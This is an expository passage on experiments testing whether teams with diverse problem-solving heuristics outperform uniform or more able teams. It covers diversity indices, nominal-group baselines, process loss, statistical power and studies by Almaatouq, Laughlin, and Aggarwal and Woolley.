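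For a trained heuristic, the counterpart of reliability is compliance, the share of a person's moves that follow the rule they learned. A test after the lesson can't measure compliance, because people may understand a method but still go back to an old habit when they get stuck. Partners who start with different methods may also teach them to each other, which is good for the pair but leaves less diversity to study.

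Combining training with a record of people's moves, first while they work alone and then while they work together, would be safer. Software could also allow each person only the moves that fit their rule. This would prevent switching and copying and give a clean test of complementarity, but the participants would do little more than Hong and Page's simulated solvers already do.

### Turning heuristics into a diversity score

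Once experimenters know each member's heuristic, they usually reduce the team's diversity to one number. Three indices are common.

- **Hong and Page's distance** between two solvers is d = (number of positions at which their lists differ) / k, where k is the length of each list. A team's score is the average over all pairs of members.
- **Standard deviation** suits numerical scores. It is s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n], where xᵢ is a member's score, x̄ the team's average and n the number of members.
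- **Blau's index** suits categories. It is B = 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of members in category j. It equals 0 when everyone is in the same category.

Two example teams of three search the random ring, where steps range from 1 to 12. Members of the reordered team all use steps of 5, 6 and 9, in the orders (5, 6, 9), (9, 5, 6) and (6, 9, 5). Members of the varied team use (5, 6, 9), (5, 6, 1) and (5, 6, 12). The standard deviation in the table is based on each member's longest step.

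| Measure | Reordered team | Varied team |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Page's distance | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of longest step | 0 | 2.45 |
| Blau's index, if order matters | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Blau's index, if order is ignored | 0 | 0.67 |
| Different steps in the team | 3 | 5 |
| Chance that a given point is a local optimum for the whole team | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |

The last row is the best guide to complementarity. A team with c different steps can get stuck at a point only if that point is higher than all c points within its reach. Since the values are random and independent, the chance of this is 1/(c + 1). The reordered team can get stuck at about 500 of the 2,000 points, the same ones where each member would get stuck alone. The varied team can get stuck at about 333. Yet Hong and Page's distance gives the reordered team the maximum score and the varied team a third of that.

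The order of the numbers can affect individual scores, because (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) may climb to different places from the same starting point.

Some of the best solvers also differ only in the order of their steps. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of Grim, Singer and colleagues' 2019 paper, reports one random landscape where six of the top nine solvers have the steps 2, 6 and 11, in every possible order, and the other three have 6, 9 and 11. By Hong and Page's measure, a team of these nine has a diversity of 79 per cent, not far below the 92 per cent expected of a random team. But it has only four different steps, while nine random solvers would have about eleven.

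Hankins and colleagues also use the Manhattan distance, which takes account of the size of the steps by adding up the differences between two lists position by position. It correctly puts (1, 2, 3) closer to (1, 2, 4) than to (1, 2, 12), whereas Hong and Page's measure treats both as equally distant from (1, 2, 3). But it doesn't solve the problem, because it puts (5, 6, 9) at a distance of 8 from (9, 5, 6), which has the same steps in a different order, and only 3 from (5, 6, 12), which has a new step.

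Coverage ignores order and counts repeated steps once. According to Hankins and colleagues, earlier work on the ring, including Singer's, suggests that coverage explains most of the benefit of diversity and that Hong and Page's distance adds little once coverage is known. They warn that coverage may be too crude for more complicated problems, and that it describes a whole team better than the difference between two people. Human tasks add another difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of the moves a person might try when scheduling a print shop.

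An experimenter can measure complementarity without such a list. Each person works alone from the same starting points until they stop, and then tries to improve the solutions where the others stopped. The share they can improve directly measures how much they would add to a team using relay search. Ruth would improve Ines's $50 schedule and Omar would not, regardless of anyone's style score. The test takes time, and people may learn from the solutions they see, so the experimenter would need several comparable problems.

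### Separating diversity from ability

Even a good index can mislead if diverse teams also differ in ability. A maximum score can cause this problem because it limits how much a strong team's scores can vary. If three people average 98 out of 100, their scores can be no further apart than 100, 100 and 94, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8. At an average of 80, they could score 100, 100 and 40, which gives a standard deviation ten times as large. Almaatouq and colleagues report that the maximum score in their room-assignment task tied average skill closely to skill diversity and made it harder to estimate the effect of either. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, an experimenter needs nearly three times as many teams to estimate their separate effects as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. A harder task, on which few people score near the maximum, reduces the problem.

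Diverse teams are also more likely to have one very good member. A team whose members score 50, 70 and 90 has the same average as a team whose members all score 70. If each team adopts its best member's answer, the first team scores 20 points higher, even though its members haven't combined their methods. When ability is normally distributed, the best of three people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best member tends to be better when ability varies more.

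When experimenters sort teams by heuristic, diversity can appear to help even when it doesn't. Suppose half the participants use a rule that earns 80 points alone, half use one that earns 60, and every team adopts its best member's answer. Mixed teams all earn 80, while uniform teams earn 80 or 60 depending on their rule, for an average of 70. Mixed teams appear to gain 10 points from diversity, though no member ever improved on another's solution. Controlling for average ability doesn't remove this apparent gain, because if the two rules are equally common among mixed and uniform teams, members of both would average 70 working alone. The right comparison is between mixed teams and uniform teams that use the better rule, which both earn 80 here.

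### How many teams an experiment needs

A study of team composition has as many independent observations as it has teams. Alegbeleye and Friedel had 72 participants but only 15 project teams. With 72 independent observations, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.33. With 15, the correlation has to be about 0.67 for the same chance of detection, which would be extraordinarily large in research on team composition. Giving each team several problems makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of teams.

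Suppose an experimenter expects mixed teams to beat equally able uniform teams by a fifth of a standard deviation of team scores, which by convention is a small effect (d = 0.2). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual 5 per cent significance test, each condition needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 teams.

A study with two conditions requires 784 teams, or 2,352 people in teams of three. Almaatouq and colleagues had 591 people in teams, which yielded 196 usable teams. That is large for this field, but a comparison of two equal halves would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. Forming teams at random makes the comparison even less sensitive, because if two styles are equally common, three-quarters of random teams of three will be mixed, leaving only about 49 of the 196 uniform.

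Measurement error further increases the number of teams needed. With a reliability of 0.74 for individual answers, some teams end up in the wrong condition, and a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.15. Detecting that takes more than 1,400 teams, or about 4,300 people. Few laboratories can recruit so many, so it makes more sense to seek a larger effect by choosing heuristics that get stuck in clearly different places. If that raised the difference to 0.50 standard deviations, and the experimenter could be sure who was using which heuristic, 126 teams would be enough.

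## What a diverse team has to beat

Once experimenters know who uses which heuristic, they still have to decide what to compare a diverse team with. "The team did better" can mean that it did better than its average member, its best member, the same people working separately, or a team with a different mix of people. The same scores can support some of these claims and contradict others.

### One score, four comparisons

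Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth move on to days with fifteen jobs. Each works alone on the same three days, and a schedule's score is its earnings as a percentage of the most the shop could earn.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Omar | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Ruth | 50 | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Best of the three | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |

They then schedule three equally difficult days as a team and average 80. Two other teams follow the same procedure. The members of one all use a single heuristic, average 70 alone and get stuck on the same schedules. The members of the other are also alike, but average 80 alone.

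| Mixed team compared with | Score to beat | Mixed team's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Its average member | 70 | +10 |
| Its best member, Ines | 75 | +5 |
| Its nominal group | 85 | −5 |
| Uniform team of equal ability | 72 | +8 |
| Uniform team of higher ability | 82 | −2 |

*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) defines weak synergy as a group beating its average member and strong synergy as a group beating its best member. The mixed team achieves both, but it earns less than its nominal group, which is the same three people working separately, with the shop running the best of their schedules each day. Ines is the best scheduler overall but not on every day, so the best schedule each day is harder to beat than her average. Researchers use "best member" to mean either the person who is best overall or whoever did best on a given task, so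 a reader has to check whether they picked that person before or after seeing the scores.

Only the last two rows compare diverse teams with uniform ones. The diverse teams' 8-point lead supports the claim that diversity helps when ability is equal. To support Hong and Page's bolder claim, that a diverse team can beat a more able one, the diverse team would have to win in the bottom row.

That lead of 8 combines two opposite effects. The uniform team's members get stuck on the same schedules, so picking the best of their separate answers gives 70, the same as any one of them. Picking the best of the mixed team's separate answers gives 85, so diversity adds 15 points before the members interact. The mixed team then loses 5 points by working together, while the uniform team gains 2, perhaps because its members catch one another's slips. If an experiment finds that a diverse team only matches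 its nominal group, interaction added nothing, but diversity may still have helped.

In the original three-job example, Ines and Ruth would have earned $60 from every start without relay search if each had worked alone and the shop had used the better schedule. On the six-point ring, solver A averages 90 alone, and the better of A's and C's separate answers averages about 93, but relay search raises the average to 100. Most of the 10-point gain over A alone comes from the solvers improving each other's solutions, which a nominal group can't do.

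### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the gap between what a group's members could achieve and what the group does achieve process loss. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* sets out the idea as an equation, which amounts to

process loss = potential productivity − actual productivity.

A team's potential depends on the task. When members' contributions add up, as when several people pack rafts for a river trip, the group should exceed its best member. In a disjunctive task, where the group needs only one good answer, it should match its best member, according to *Task performance*, University of Oregon lecture notes on Steiner's scheme. If we take the best answer each day as the mixed team's potential, its process loss is 85 − 80 = 5 points.

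This standard is too low for a team whose members can build on one another's solutions. Solvers A and C could score only 93, the better of their separate answers, and still show no process loss, even though combining their heuristics would have got them to 100. A diverse team's potential is the score at which no member can improve the solution further, and it can't be worked out from solo scores.

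### How often one member solves it by chance

Groups also have an advantage that has nothing to do with how they work. The more people there are, the likelier it is that one of them can solve the problem. If each person has a chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one of n independent people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If people work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 66 per cent of the time, and at least one of six will succeed 88 per cent of the time.

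*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) applied this formula to an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. About twenty years earlier, Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and five groups of four. Two of the puzzles involved ferrying travellers across a river without leaving certain combinations together, and the third involved moving a stack of discs.

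| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Formula's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 14% | 60% | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% | 40% | 33% |

For the husbands and discs puzzles, the difference between the predicted and actual results was well within chance. Having one able member would explain nearly all of the groups' success on these two puzzles, which Shaw had credited to members discussing and correcting one another's suggestions. The missionaries puzzle does not fit the formula, but the sample was so small that this is weak evidence. If a tenth of all students could solve the puzzle, a sample of 21 would still contain no solver about one time in nine. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, later used Lorge and Solomon's approach as the baseline for two more experiments.

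The formula works for groups that an experimenter forms at random, but it fails when the experimenter sorts people by heuristic, because members who search in the same way tend to succeed and fail together. For example, three people might each be able to solve 30 per cent of a set of problems. As a nominal group, they solve 30 per cent if they can all solve the same problems, 66 per cent if their successes are independent, and 90 per cent if no two of them can solve the same problem.

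Lorge and Solomon also considered how a group might solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. Thirteen of Shaw's 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. Lorge and Solomon therefore treated the puzzle as having two stages. If 15 per cent of people can do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither, then 61 per cent of groups of four will succeed, almost exactly the share Shaw observed. That 61 per cent includes 13 percentage points from groups in which nobody could have solved the whole puzzle alone. Those groups succeed through complementarity, but Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages partly to reproduce Shaw's result, so the calculation shows only that pooling different abilities could explain that result.

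### Groups that beat the best individual

Patrick Laughlin's letters-to-numbers experiments provide stronger evidence that a group can outperform its best member. The experimenter randomly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solvers try to find the code in as few rounds as possible. In each round, they propose a sum, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters, such as F. They then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right.

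In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues gave two of these problems to individuals and to groups of two to five people. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations, with no difference between the three sizes. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately.

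Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern among 90 students. Groups of three took 6.7 rounds on average, against 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs took 8.9, the same as the best of two. The study had only ten groups of three, but the comparison was demanding because Wiley and Jensen chose the best individual by their results on the same problem the groups were solving.

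Groups could do this mainly because members could prove a good idea to one another. Suppose someone proposes adding all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so if the experimenter answers "DE", D must be 4 and E must be 5. Few people may think of this, but everyone in the group can check it. The problem also takes many steps, which gives several members the chance to contribute an idea or catch a mistake. Groups of three chose equations that made it possible to identify an average of 1.6 letters per round, compared with 1.2 for the best individuals.

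Groups do less well when they can't prove that an answer is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to infer a rule from evidence, which can rule out a wrong hypothesis but may leave several plausible ones. Groups given enough time matched the best individuals but did not beat them. Some hypotheses emerged only in the group, but very few of these were correct.

None of this shows that heuristic diversity was responsible. The letters-to-numbers groups may have won because their members searched differently, or because three people using the same method make fewer arithmetic mistakes than one. Wiley and Jensen compared groups by how many members could solve an algebra problem, but that is diversity of skill, and one of their categories contained only one three-person group.

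### When the problem gets more complex

If groups need a problem with many steps to have an advantage, that advantage should grow as problems become more complex. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues tested this with the room-assignment task in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021). They first gave 1,200 people several problems to do alone. Of the 828 who took part in the second phase, 237 worked alone and the rest worked in groups of three. Group members could send text messages and move different students at the same time. The researchers analysed the effect of the groups' composition separately.

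Every group and individual had up to ten minutes for each of five problems, one at each level of complexity. A simple problem might have six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a complex one 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers ranked the problems by how much work a computer program needed to find the best solution. Problems ranked as more complex were also harder for people. Between the lowest level and the highest, average scores fell from about 95 to 85 per cent of the maximum, and the time taken rose from two minutes to six.

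The researchers formed nominal groups by drawing sets of three people who had worked alone. They compared the interacting groups with a random member of each set, and with the members who had scored highest, been fastest and been most efficient (score divided by time) in the first phase.

At every level of complexity, groups scored higher than the random individual (by about 0.13 standard deviations overall) and lower than the highest-scoring one (by about 0.08). Groups were no faster on simple problems, but on the most complex ones they were faster than the random and highest-scoring individuals and as fast as the fastest. Efficiency changed most with complexity. Groups were much less efficient than the selected individuals on simple problems, but more efficient than all of them on the most complex ones.

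Almaatouq and colleagues used timestamps on every move to see where groups gained and lost time. At every level of complexity, groups produced a first solution sooner than individuals, but they kept searching longer after finding their best one and took longer to decide to submit. They reached their best solution sooner than the fastest individuals only on complex problems. Working in a group therefore took a roughly fixed amount of extra time, but its benefit grew with complexity.

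Groups also tried more solutions and searched more widely than individuals did, but they didn't find better solutions than the highest-scoring individuals. They showed process loss, failing to submit the best solution they had found about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those individuals.

The efficiency result counts elapsed time, but a group of three uses three people's time. Someone who pays by the hour would often do better to assign the problem to the most efficient person and give the other two different work. The result is also weak evidence about whether diversity helps only on hard problems, because Hong and Page's model concerns the quality of the final solution, and the advantage groups gained from greater complexity here was in speed.

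*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for video calls and found the reverse pattern. Groups of three averaged 100 per cent of the maximum score on simple problems, compared with 94 per cent for individuals, but 90 per cent on complex ones, where individuals again averaged 94. The difference on complex problems fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers treated each participant as a separate observation, although the 21 people in each group condition made up only seven groups. The complex problems, with eight students and six rooms, were also far simpler than the hardest in the earlier study. Working in a group may also have helped much less because one member shared the screen for everyone, so people couldn't move students simultaneously as they could in the text-chat version.

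### Twenty tasks instead of one

In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much group advantage depends on the task. They collected 102 tasks from published experiments and described each by 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer, whether people can divide it into parts, and how much creative thinking it takes. Online workers rated the tasks on nearly all of these features. The features give each task a position on a map, so researchers can measure how similar any two tasks are.

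They then ran 20 of the tasks, each at three levels of complexity, with 1,231 people: 193 worked alone, and the rest formed 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. With two group sizes, that made 120 group conditions. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93 per cent of these conditions, but beat its best member in only 26 per cent. Depending on the condition, group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

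A researcher who had run only the word-construction task would have concluded that groups outperform even their best members. Room assignment alone would have suggested that groups beat the average person but not the best, and Whac-a-Mole alone that they have no advantage. Greater complexity increased the groups' advantage over a random individual in room assignment but reduced it in Whac-a-Mole.

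The usual way of classifying tasks explained little of this. Word construction and advertisement writing both count as idea-generation tasks, but groups beat the best individual only at word construction. Hu and colleagues think this is because anyone can check whether a word exists, while a group can argue at length about whether an advertisement is appealing. This explanation fits Laughlin's results.

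To find out whether task features could predict group advantage, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. They expressed group advantage as a ratio, where 1 means that a group did as well as the individual it was compared with. For comparisons with the best individual, the model's typical error was 0.28. A model based on the usual task types had a typical error of 0.37, which was no better than ignoring the task. The most useful feature was whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer, followed by how creative the task was. Groups also did better on tasks they could divide, and worse when they couldn't be sure a solution would work.

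This is progress, but an error of 0.28 is still large. If the model predicts a ratio of 1.1, the group could easily do worse than its best member. Five new tasks are also too few to show how well the model would do on tasks in general. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of its error by resampling data points from those five tasks, which doesn't allow for the chance that another five would have been harder to predict.

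Even with 20 tasks, the results for creative tasks depend on the choice of comparison. When people thought of ways to group foods, interacting groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, which counts as a strong group advantage. Earlier brainstorming studies compared interacting groups with nominal groups, whose members worked separately and had their ideas pooled and duplicates removed. The nominal groups usually produced more ideas. The same interacting group can therefore produce more ideas than the best individual but fewer than a nominal group.

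### Reading a diversity result from one task

Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how risky it is to generalise from one task. Groups beat their best member in five of the 20 tasks. A researcher choosing one task at random would have had a 75 per cent chance of picking none of those five, and one choosing three tasks would have had a 40 per cent chance. The researchers did not sort their groups by heuristic, so the experiment can't show where diversity helps. But the benefit of heuristic diversity could vary just as widely, because it too depends on whether members can recognise a better solution and build on it.

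Finding no benefit from diversity in advertisement writing would be weak evidence against the model, because the members might have had complementary methods but been unable to agree on which advertisement was best. Finding a benefit on a letters-to-numbers problem would show that diversity can help when people can prove their ideas to one another, but would give little reason to expect the same from a team choosing a marketing strategy. Testing more teams on the same task would make either result more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for other tasks.

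## Experiments that vary the heuristics within a team

The first of the five claims is that more heuristic diversity helps a team when ability is equal. Almaatouq and colleagues tested something close to this in the experiment where they classed people as optimizers or resolvers. They compared teams of three with other teams of three, so the result does not depend on whether teams beat individuals.

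### The room-assignment teams

The researchers registered their questions, sample size and main analysis before collecting data. They tested 1,200 people alone on five room problems and measured each person's skill by their total score on the two moderately complex ones. To measure social perceptiveness, they counted each person's correct answers on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people look at 36 pairs of eyes and choose one of four words for the emotion in each.

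For the team phase, the researchers split people at the median of skill and of social perceptiveness and sorted them into six blocks. Three blocks contained people with high social perceptiveness, and three contained people with low social perceptiveness. In each set of three, one block was highly skilled, one was less skilled and one was mixed. The researchers drew each team at random from a single block, which produced far more teams of three skilled or three perceptive people than random grouping would have. They did not form blocks by style, so they left it to chance whether a team contained both optimizers and resolvers.

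Three of the four factors they examined predicted the scores of the 196 teams.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval | Importance for prediction (average skill = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.53 | 100 |
| Skill diversity | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 | about 20 |
| Social perceptiveness | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.21 | about 8 |

A coefficient of 0.40 means that a team whose average skill is one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise identical team is expected to score 0.40 standard deviations higher. The fourth factor was diversity of style. There was no detectable difference in score between teams with both optimizers and resolvers and teams with only one kind. None of the four factors had a detectable effect on how long teams took or on their score per minute.

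The last column of the table comes from a stricter test. The researchers fitted a model to all the teams but one, used it to predict the remaining team's score, and repeated this for every team. The model accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in scores. They then shuffled one factor at a time among the teams and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling average skill worsened them about five times as much as shuffling skill diversity and nearly twelve times as much as shuffling social perceptiveness. The researchers also searched through 100 models that were more elaborate, with 19 facts about the members, including their age, gender and several measures of style. The best result rose to 45 per cent, and average skill was still the most important factor.

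The researchers link the positive coefficient for skill diversity to Hong and Page's model. However, that model concerns differences in method, and teams with a wider spread of skill may have done better simply because their best member was usually stronger.

### How much the null result rules out

In some respects this was a good test of the first claim. The researchers measured skill on the task itself, chose a measure of style that had little to do with skill, and adjusted for each team's average, so a mixed team could not win merely because one style was better than the other. They were surprised to find no detectable benefit.

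The test was not very sensitive, though. With perhaps only 49 uniform teams, and with the other factors explaining a quarter of the variation in team scores, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations. Allowing for errors in classifying people's styles, the true difference would have to be about 0.54 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment would have missed a true benefit of 0.3, which would matter to anyone putting teams together, about two times in three.

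The experiment coded each person's style as one of two categories, which also limited how diverse a team could be. Every mixed team of three had two members with one style and one with the other, so the experiment could not show what happens when all three members work differently.

The two styles also may not complement each other. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, cannot share a room. Ana is worth 10 points in room 1 and 4 in room 2, and Ben is worth 9 in room 1 and 5 in room 2. An optimizer first puts both in room 1, then moves Ben because moving him loses fewer points. That scores 15. A resolver separates them first, and might put Ana in room 2 and Ben in room 1, which scores 13. Moving either student alone would then put the two together, so an optimizer or a resolver who moves one student at a time is stuck at 13. Someone who swaps pairs of students can get from 13 to 15 in one step.

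An optimizer could also escape by starting again with both students in room 1, so the order of the stages may matter somewhat. But if optimizers and resolvers make mostly the same small moves once they have a valid solution, they share most of their local optima, so mixing them adds little. This is an inference from the definitions of the two styles.

The experiment is therefore fair evidence against a large benefit from mixing these two approaches on this task. It is much weaker evidence about mixing heuristics that get stuck at different solutions. Almaatouq and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that diversity in general has no effect.

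### Visual styles and errors

Other experimenters have sorted people into object visualizers, who picture things in detail, and spatial visualizers, who picture how the parts fit together. Aggarwal and Woolley (2013), in *Do you see what I see?*, examined how these styles affect the mistakes teams make in carrying out a task. Aggarwal's dissertation, *Cognitive Style Diversity in Teams*, contains both of their experiments and gives the detailed results.

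For the first experiment, the researchers deliberately sought extreme differences in visual style. From 2,494 people who answered online questionnaires, they selected 140 who were high in one style and low in the other, and put them in teams of two. Each team shared a screen showing a maze of corridors that contained twelve unfamiliar objects, and had to find and tag three pairs of identical ones. One person steered with a joystick and the other tagged. In pretests, spatial visualizers had been good at finding their way but not at recognising the objects, and object visualizers had been the reverse. In mixed teams, the spatial visualizer always steered and the object visualizer always tagged, so each had the job that suited them.

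The partners could not talk during the first maze. They then had two minutes to plan, and could talk throughout the second maze. On a scale from 1 to 3, observers rated how much each pair's planning dealt with details such as who should do what and in which order.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Wrong tags, first maze | Wrong tags, second maze | Attention to detail in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
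| One spatial, one object | 30 | 51% | 45% | 1.90 |
| Both spatial | 20 | 51% | 36% | 2.25 |
| Both object | 20 | 57% | 47% | 1.35 |

Mixed pairs did not make detectably fewer errors, even on a task designed to require both strengths. In the second maze they did slightly worse than pairs of spatial visualizers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Planning mattered more, as pairs that gave more attention to detail made fewer errors in the second maze, after adjusting for their errors in the first and for the type of pair. Errors measure only part of performance, however, because a cautious pair could avoid wrong tags by tagging very little.

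In the second experiment, 231 people worked in 64 randomly formed teams of two to five. They had five minutes to plan and twenty to build a house, a garage and a swimming pool from toy blocks, following rules such as that the pool must have a diving board. The researchers measured errors by the total penalty for broken rules. Teams whose members differed more in object visualization incurred higher penalties (standardized coefficient 0.35). Differences in spatial visualization had no detectable effect.

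Aggarwal and Woolley attribute the errors to disagreement about how to work. After planning, members of teams more diverse in object visualization agreed less about the importance of matters such as dividing up the time. Teams that agreed less broke more rules, and once the researchers took agreement into account, the coefficient for diversity fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign teams to agree or disagree, so a muddled planning session could have caused both the disagreement and the errors. Penalties also averaged about 6,300 points but reached 47,200 in the worst team, so a few teams with very high penalties could have influenced the result a good deal.

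These experiments are better evidence about the drawbacks of diversity than about its benefits, because a count of broken rules doesn't measure how good a team's pool is. A team that has forgotten the diving board needs someone to check the instructions, not another way of searching for a better pool.

The dissertation also contains two experiments in which teams typed a complicated text into a shared document. In the first, with 49 groups, those that were more diverse in verbal style did worse (a correlation of −0.28). In the second, with 105 groups, the correlations were close to zero (0.06 and 0.02 on two rounds of typing). In both experiments, groups with more members who were strong in several styles did better. Aggarwal argues that such people add resources without making it harder for members to understand one another. Another possible explanation is that they are more capable in general.

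### Style, experience and new ideas

Diversity of style looks more useful when teams have to be creative. Aggarwal and Woolley (2019), in *Team Creativity, Cognition, and Cognitive Style Diversity*, followed 112 teams of business students through a semester-long project. According to the dissertation version, the course assigned 463 students to teams at random, and each team interviewed a senior manager and wrote up the case. The researchers judged creativity by the number of diagrams and charts in the final report, how many different kinds there were, and how original two raters found them.

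Teams whose members differed more in object, spatial and verbal style did better on all three measures. The standardized coefficient was 0.21 for each measure, after adjusting for the year, team size, and gender and ethnic diversity. Style diversity explained an additional 4 or 5 per cent of the variation. The three results are not independent, because teams that drew more diagrams also tended to draw more kinds of diagram (a correlation of 0.85).

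Midway through the project, members of the more diverse teams had a better shared sense of who was good at what, but agreed less about priorities. Teams with a better shared sense of members' skills also made more diagrams and more kinds of diagram. Aggarwal and Woolley explain the better shared sense by suggesting that differences between members make it easier to see who has which skill. Hong and Page describe a different benefit, in which one member improves a solution on which another was stuck. A team that knows its members' skills can benefit without this happening, for example by giving the charts to the person who draws them best.

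The best-member problem arises here too, because a more diverse team is more likely to include a strong visualizer, who may draw most of the diagrams. The researchers did not have students make diagrams alone first, so they cannot separate the benefit of a mixed team from the benefit of having one strong visualizer.

In Dutcher and Rodet's (2018) *Which Two Heads are Better than One?*, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a cardboard box, first alone and then in pairs formed by the experimenters. They also rated their own experience in thirteen areas of the arts, science and other pursuits. Pairs with more diverse experience produced more ideas, especially when the partners had similar amounts of experience. After controlling for experience, the researchers detected no effect of differences in gender, race, social background or personality.

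This supports the view that identity is at most a rough indicator of the differences that help. But experience gives people facts and examples as well as methods. Someone who has kept rabbits and someone who has built stage sets will think of different uses for a box even if they approach the task the same way. Dutcher and Rodet also treat a team's ability as depending on how many distinct experiences its members have between them, which makes diversity hard to separate from having more experience. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a group's level of experience raises its creative output by about 12 to 25 per cent.

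Aggarwal suggests that diversity of style helps on creative tasks, because they benefit from varied ideas, and hurts on tasks that demand careful execution. The results fit that account, but the creative project and the execution tasks differed in more than the need for creativity. Students worked on the project for months and chose how to divide it up, while the block-building teams were strangers with 25 minutes. Teams might make fewer errors with blocks if they had a semester to learn what each member tends to overlook. An experimenter would have to give the same teams both kinds of work to separate the effect of the task from that of time.

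### A middling amount of diversity

If diversity brings both new approaches and trouble coordinating, teams might do best with a moderate amount. Performance would then rise with diversity to a peak and fall again, in an inverted U. Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams*, a study of 98 teams of two to five people. The teams spent up to four hours on tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgments and negotiation. The researchers combined each team's scores into a single measure of general performance, which they call collective intelligence.

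Collective intelligence had almost no linear relationship with diversity of style (a correlation of −0.06). When the researchers fitted a curve, they found a statistically significant inverted U (p = 0.03), which explained an additional 3 per cent of the variation in collective intelligence. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the peak was close to the average level of diversity. Teams one standard deviation above or below the peak would score about 0.14 standard deviations lower than teams at the peak, and teams two standard deviations away about 0.56 lower.

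The curve matters mainly for teams that are unusually uniform or unusually mixed, and a sample of 98 contains only a handful of those. A statistically significant curve doesn't establish that performance falls on both sides of the peak, because performance that rises and then levels off can also produce one. For a firmer test, the researchers would have to show separately that performance rises with diversity among the less diverse teams and falls with it among the more diverse ones.

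The same teams then played ten rounds of a game in which members could not communicate. In each round, everyone chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. If all chose 40, each earned 4,000 points, but anyone who chose 40 while another member chose 0 lost 800. Choosing 0 guaranteed 2,400. Teams with higher collective intelligence improved faster over the ten rounds. Diversity of style had almost no direct correlation with improvement (−0.05), but the researchers estimated that high levels of it slowed improvement indirectly, by lowering collective intelligence. This estimate depends on the same uncertain curve. The game also rewards guessing what teammates will do, and similar people may well be better at that.

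These teams and the block-building teams probably overlap. The two samples have the same average age, the same share of men, and the same averages and spreads on the object and spatial scales. If many of the same people took part, the extra errors in the block task and the downward slope of the inverted U are not independent evidence that diversity of style has drawbacks.

### Assigning methods to teams

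Experimenters can separate the effects of method from those of personality by randomly assigning people a method to use. Sayama and Dionne (2014) did this in several classroom experiments, described in *Studying Collective Human Decision Making and Creativity with Evolutionary Computation*, but they gave everyone in a group the same method.

They started from a computer model in which a group's ideas evolve as members act on them in six ways. A member can advocate, criticise, improve or randomly change an idea, combine two ideas, or invent a new one. Simulated groups that used all six equally often found better ideas than groups that relied mostly on one or two. In the most successful groups every member used the same even mixture, so this result does not show a benefit from members differing in their heuristics.

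In one experiment, 45 students in 12 groups wrote catchphrases for an unremarkable laptop. The experimenters told the leaders of four groups to encourage criticism and small improvements, told the leaders of four others to encourage wild new ideas, and gave the remaining four no special instructions. The groups told to be creative produced more phrases than those without instructions, but an outside audience of students did not rate their final choices significantly higher. A later experiment, in which groups designed moving patterns on a computer, had much the same result.

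Sayama and Dionne conclude that people without special instructions naturally balance creativity with criticism, and that this balance helps. Their evidence is weak. The ratings did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment, and the catchphrase experiment had four groups in each condition, so it could have detected only very large differences.

Another of their experiments came closer to varying heuristics directly. Seven groups designed patterns with software that let them combine two patterns, alter one pattern, do both or do neither. The researchers then reshuffled the groups twice and repeated the exercise, which gave 21 designs. The class rated designs from groups with both tools higher than designs from groups with neither. The sample was small, and the 21 students who rated the designs had also made them. More importantly, everyone in a group had the same tools,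 so the result suggests that a larger repertoire helps, which would also be true of one person working alone.

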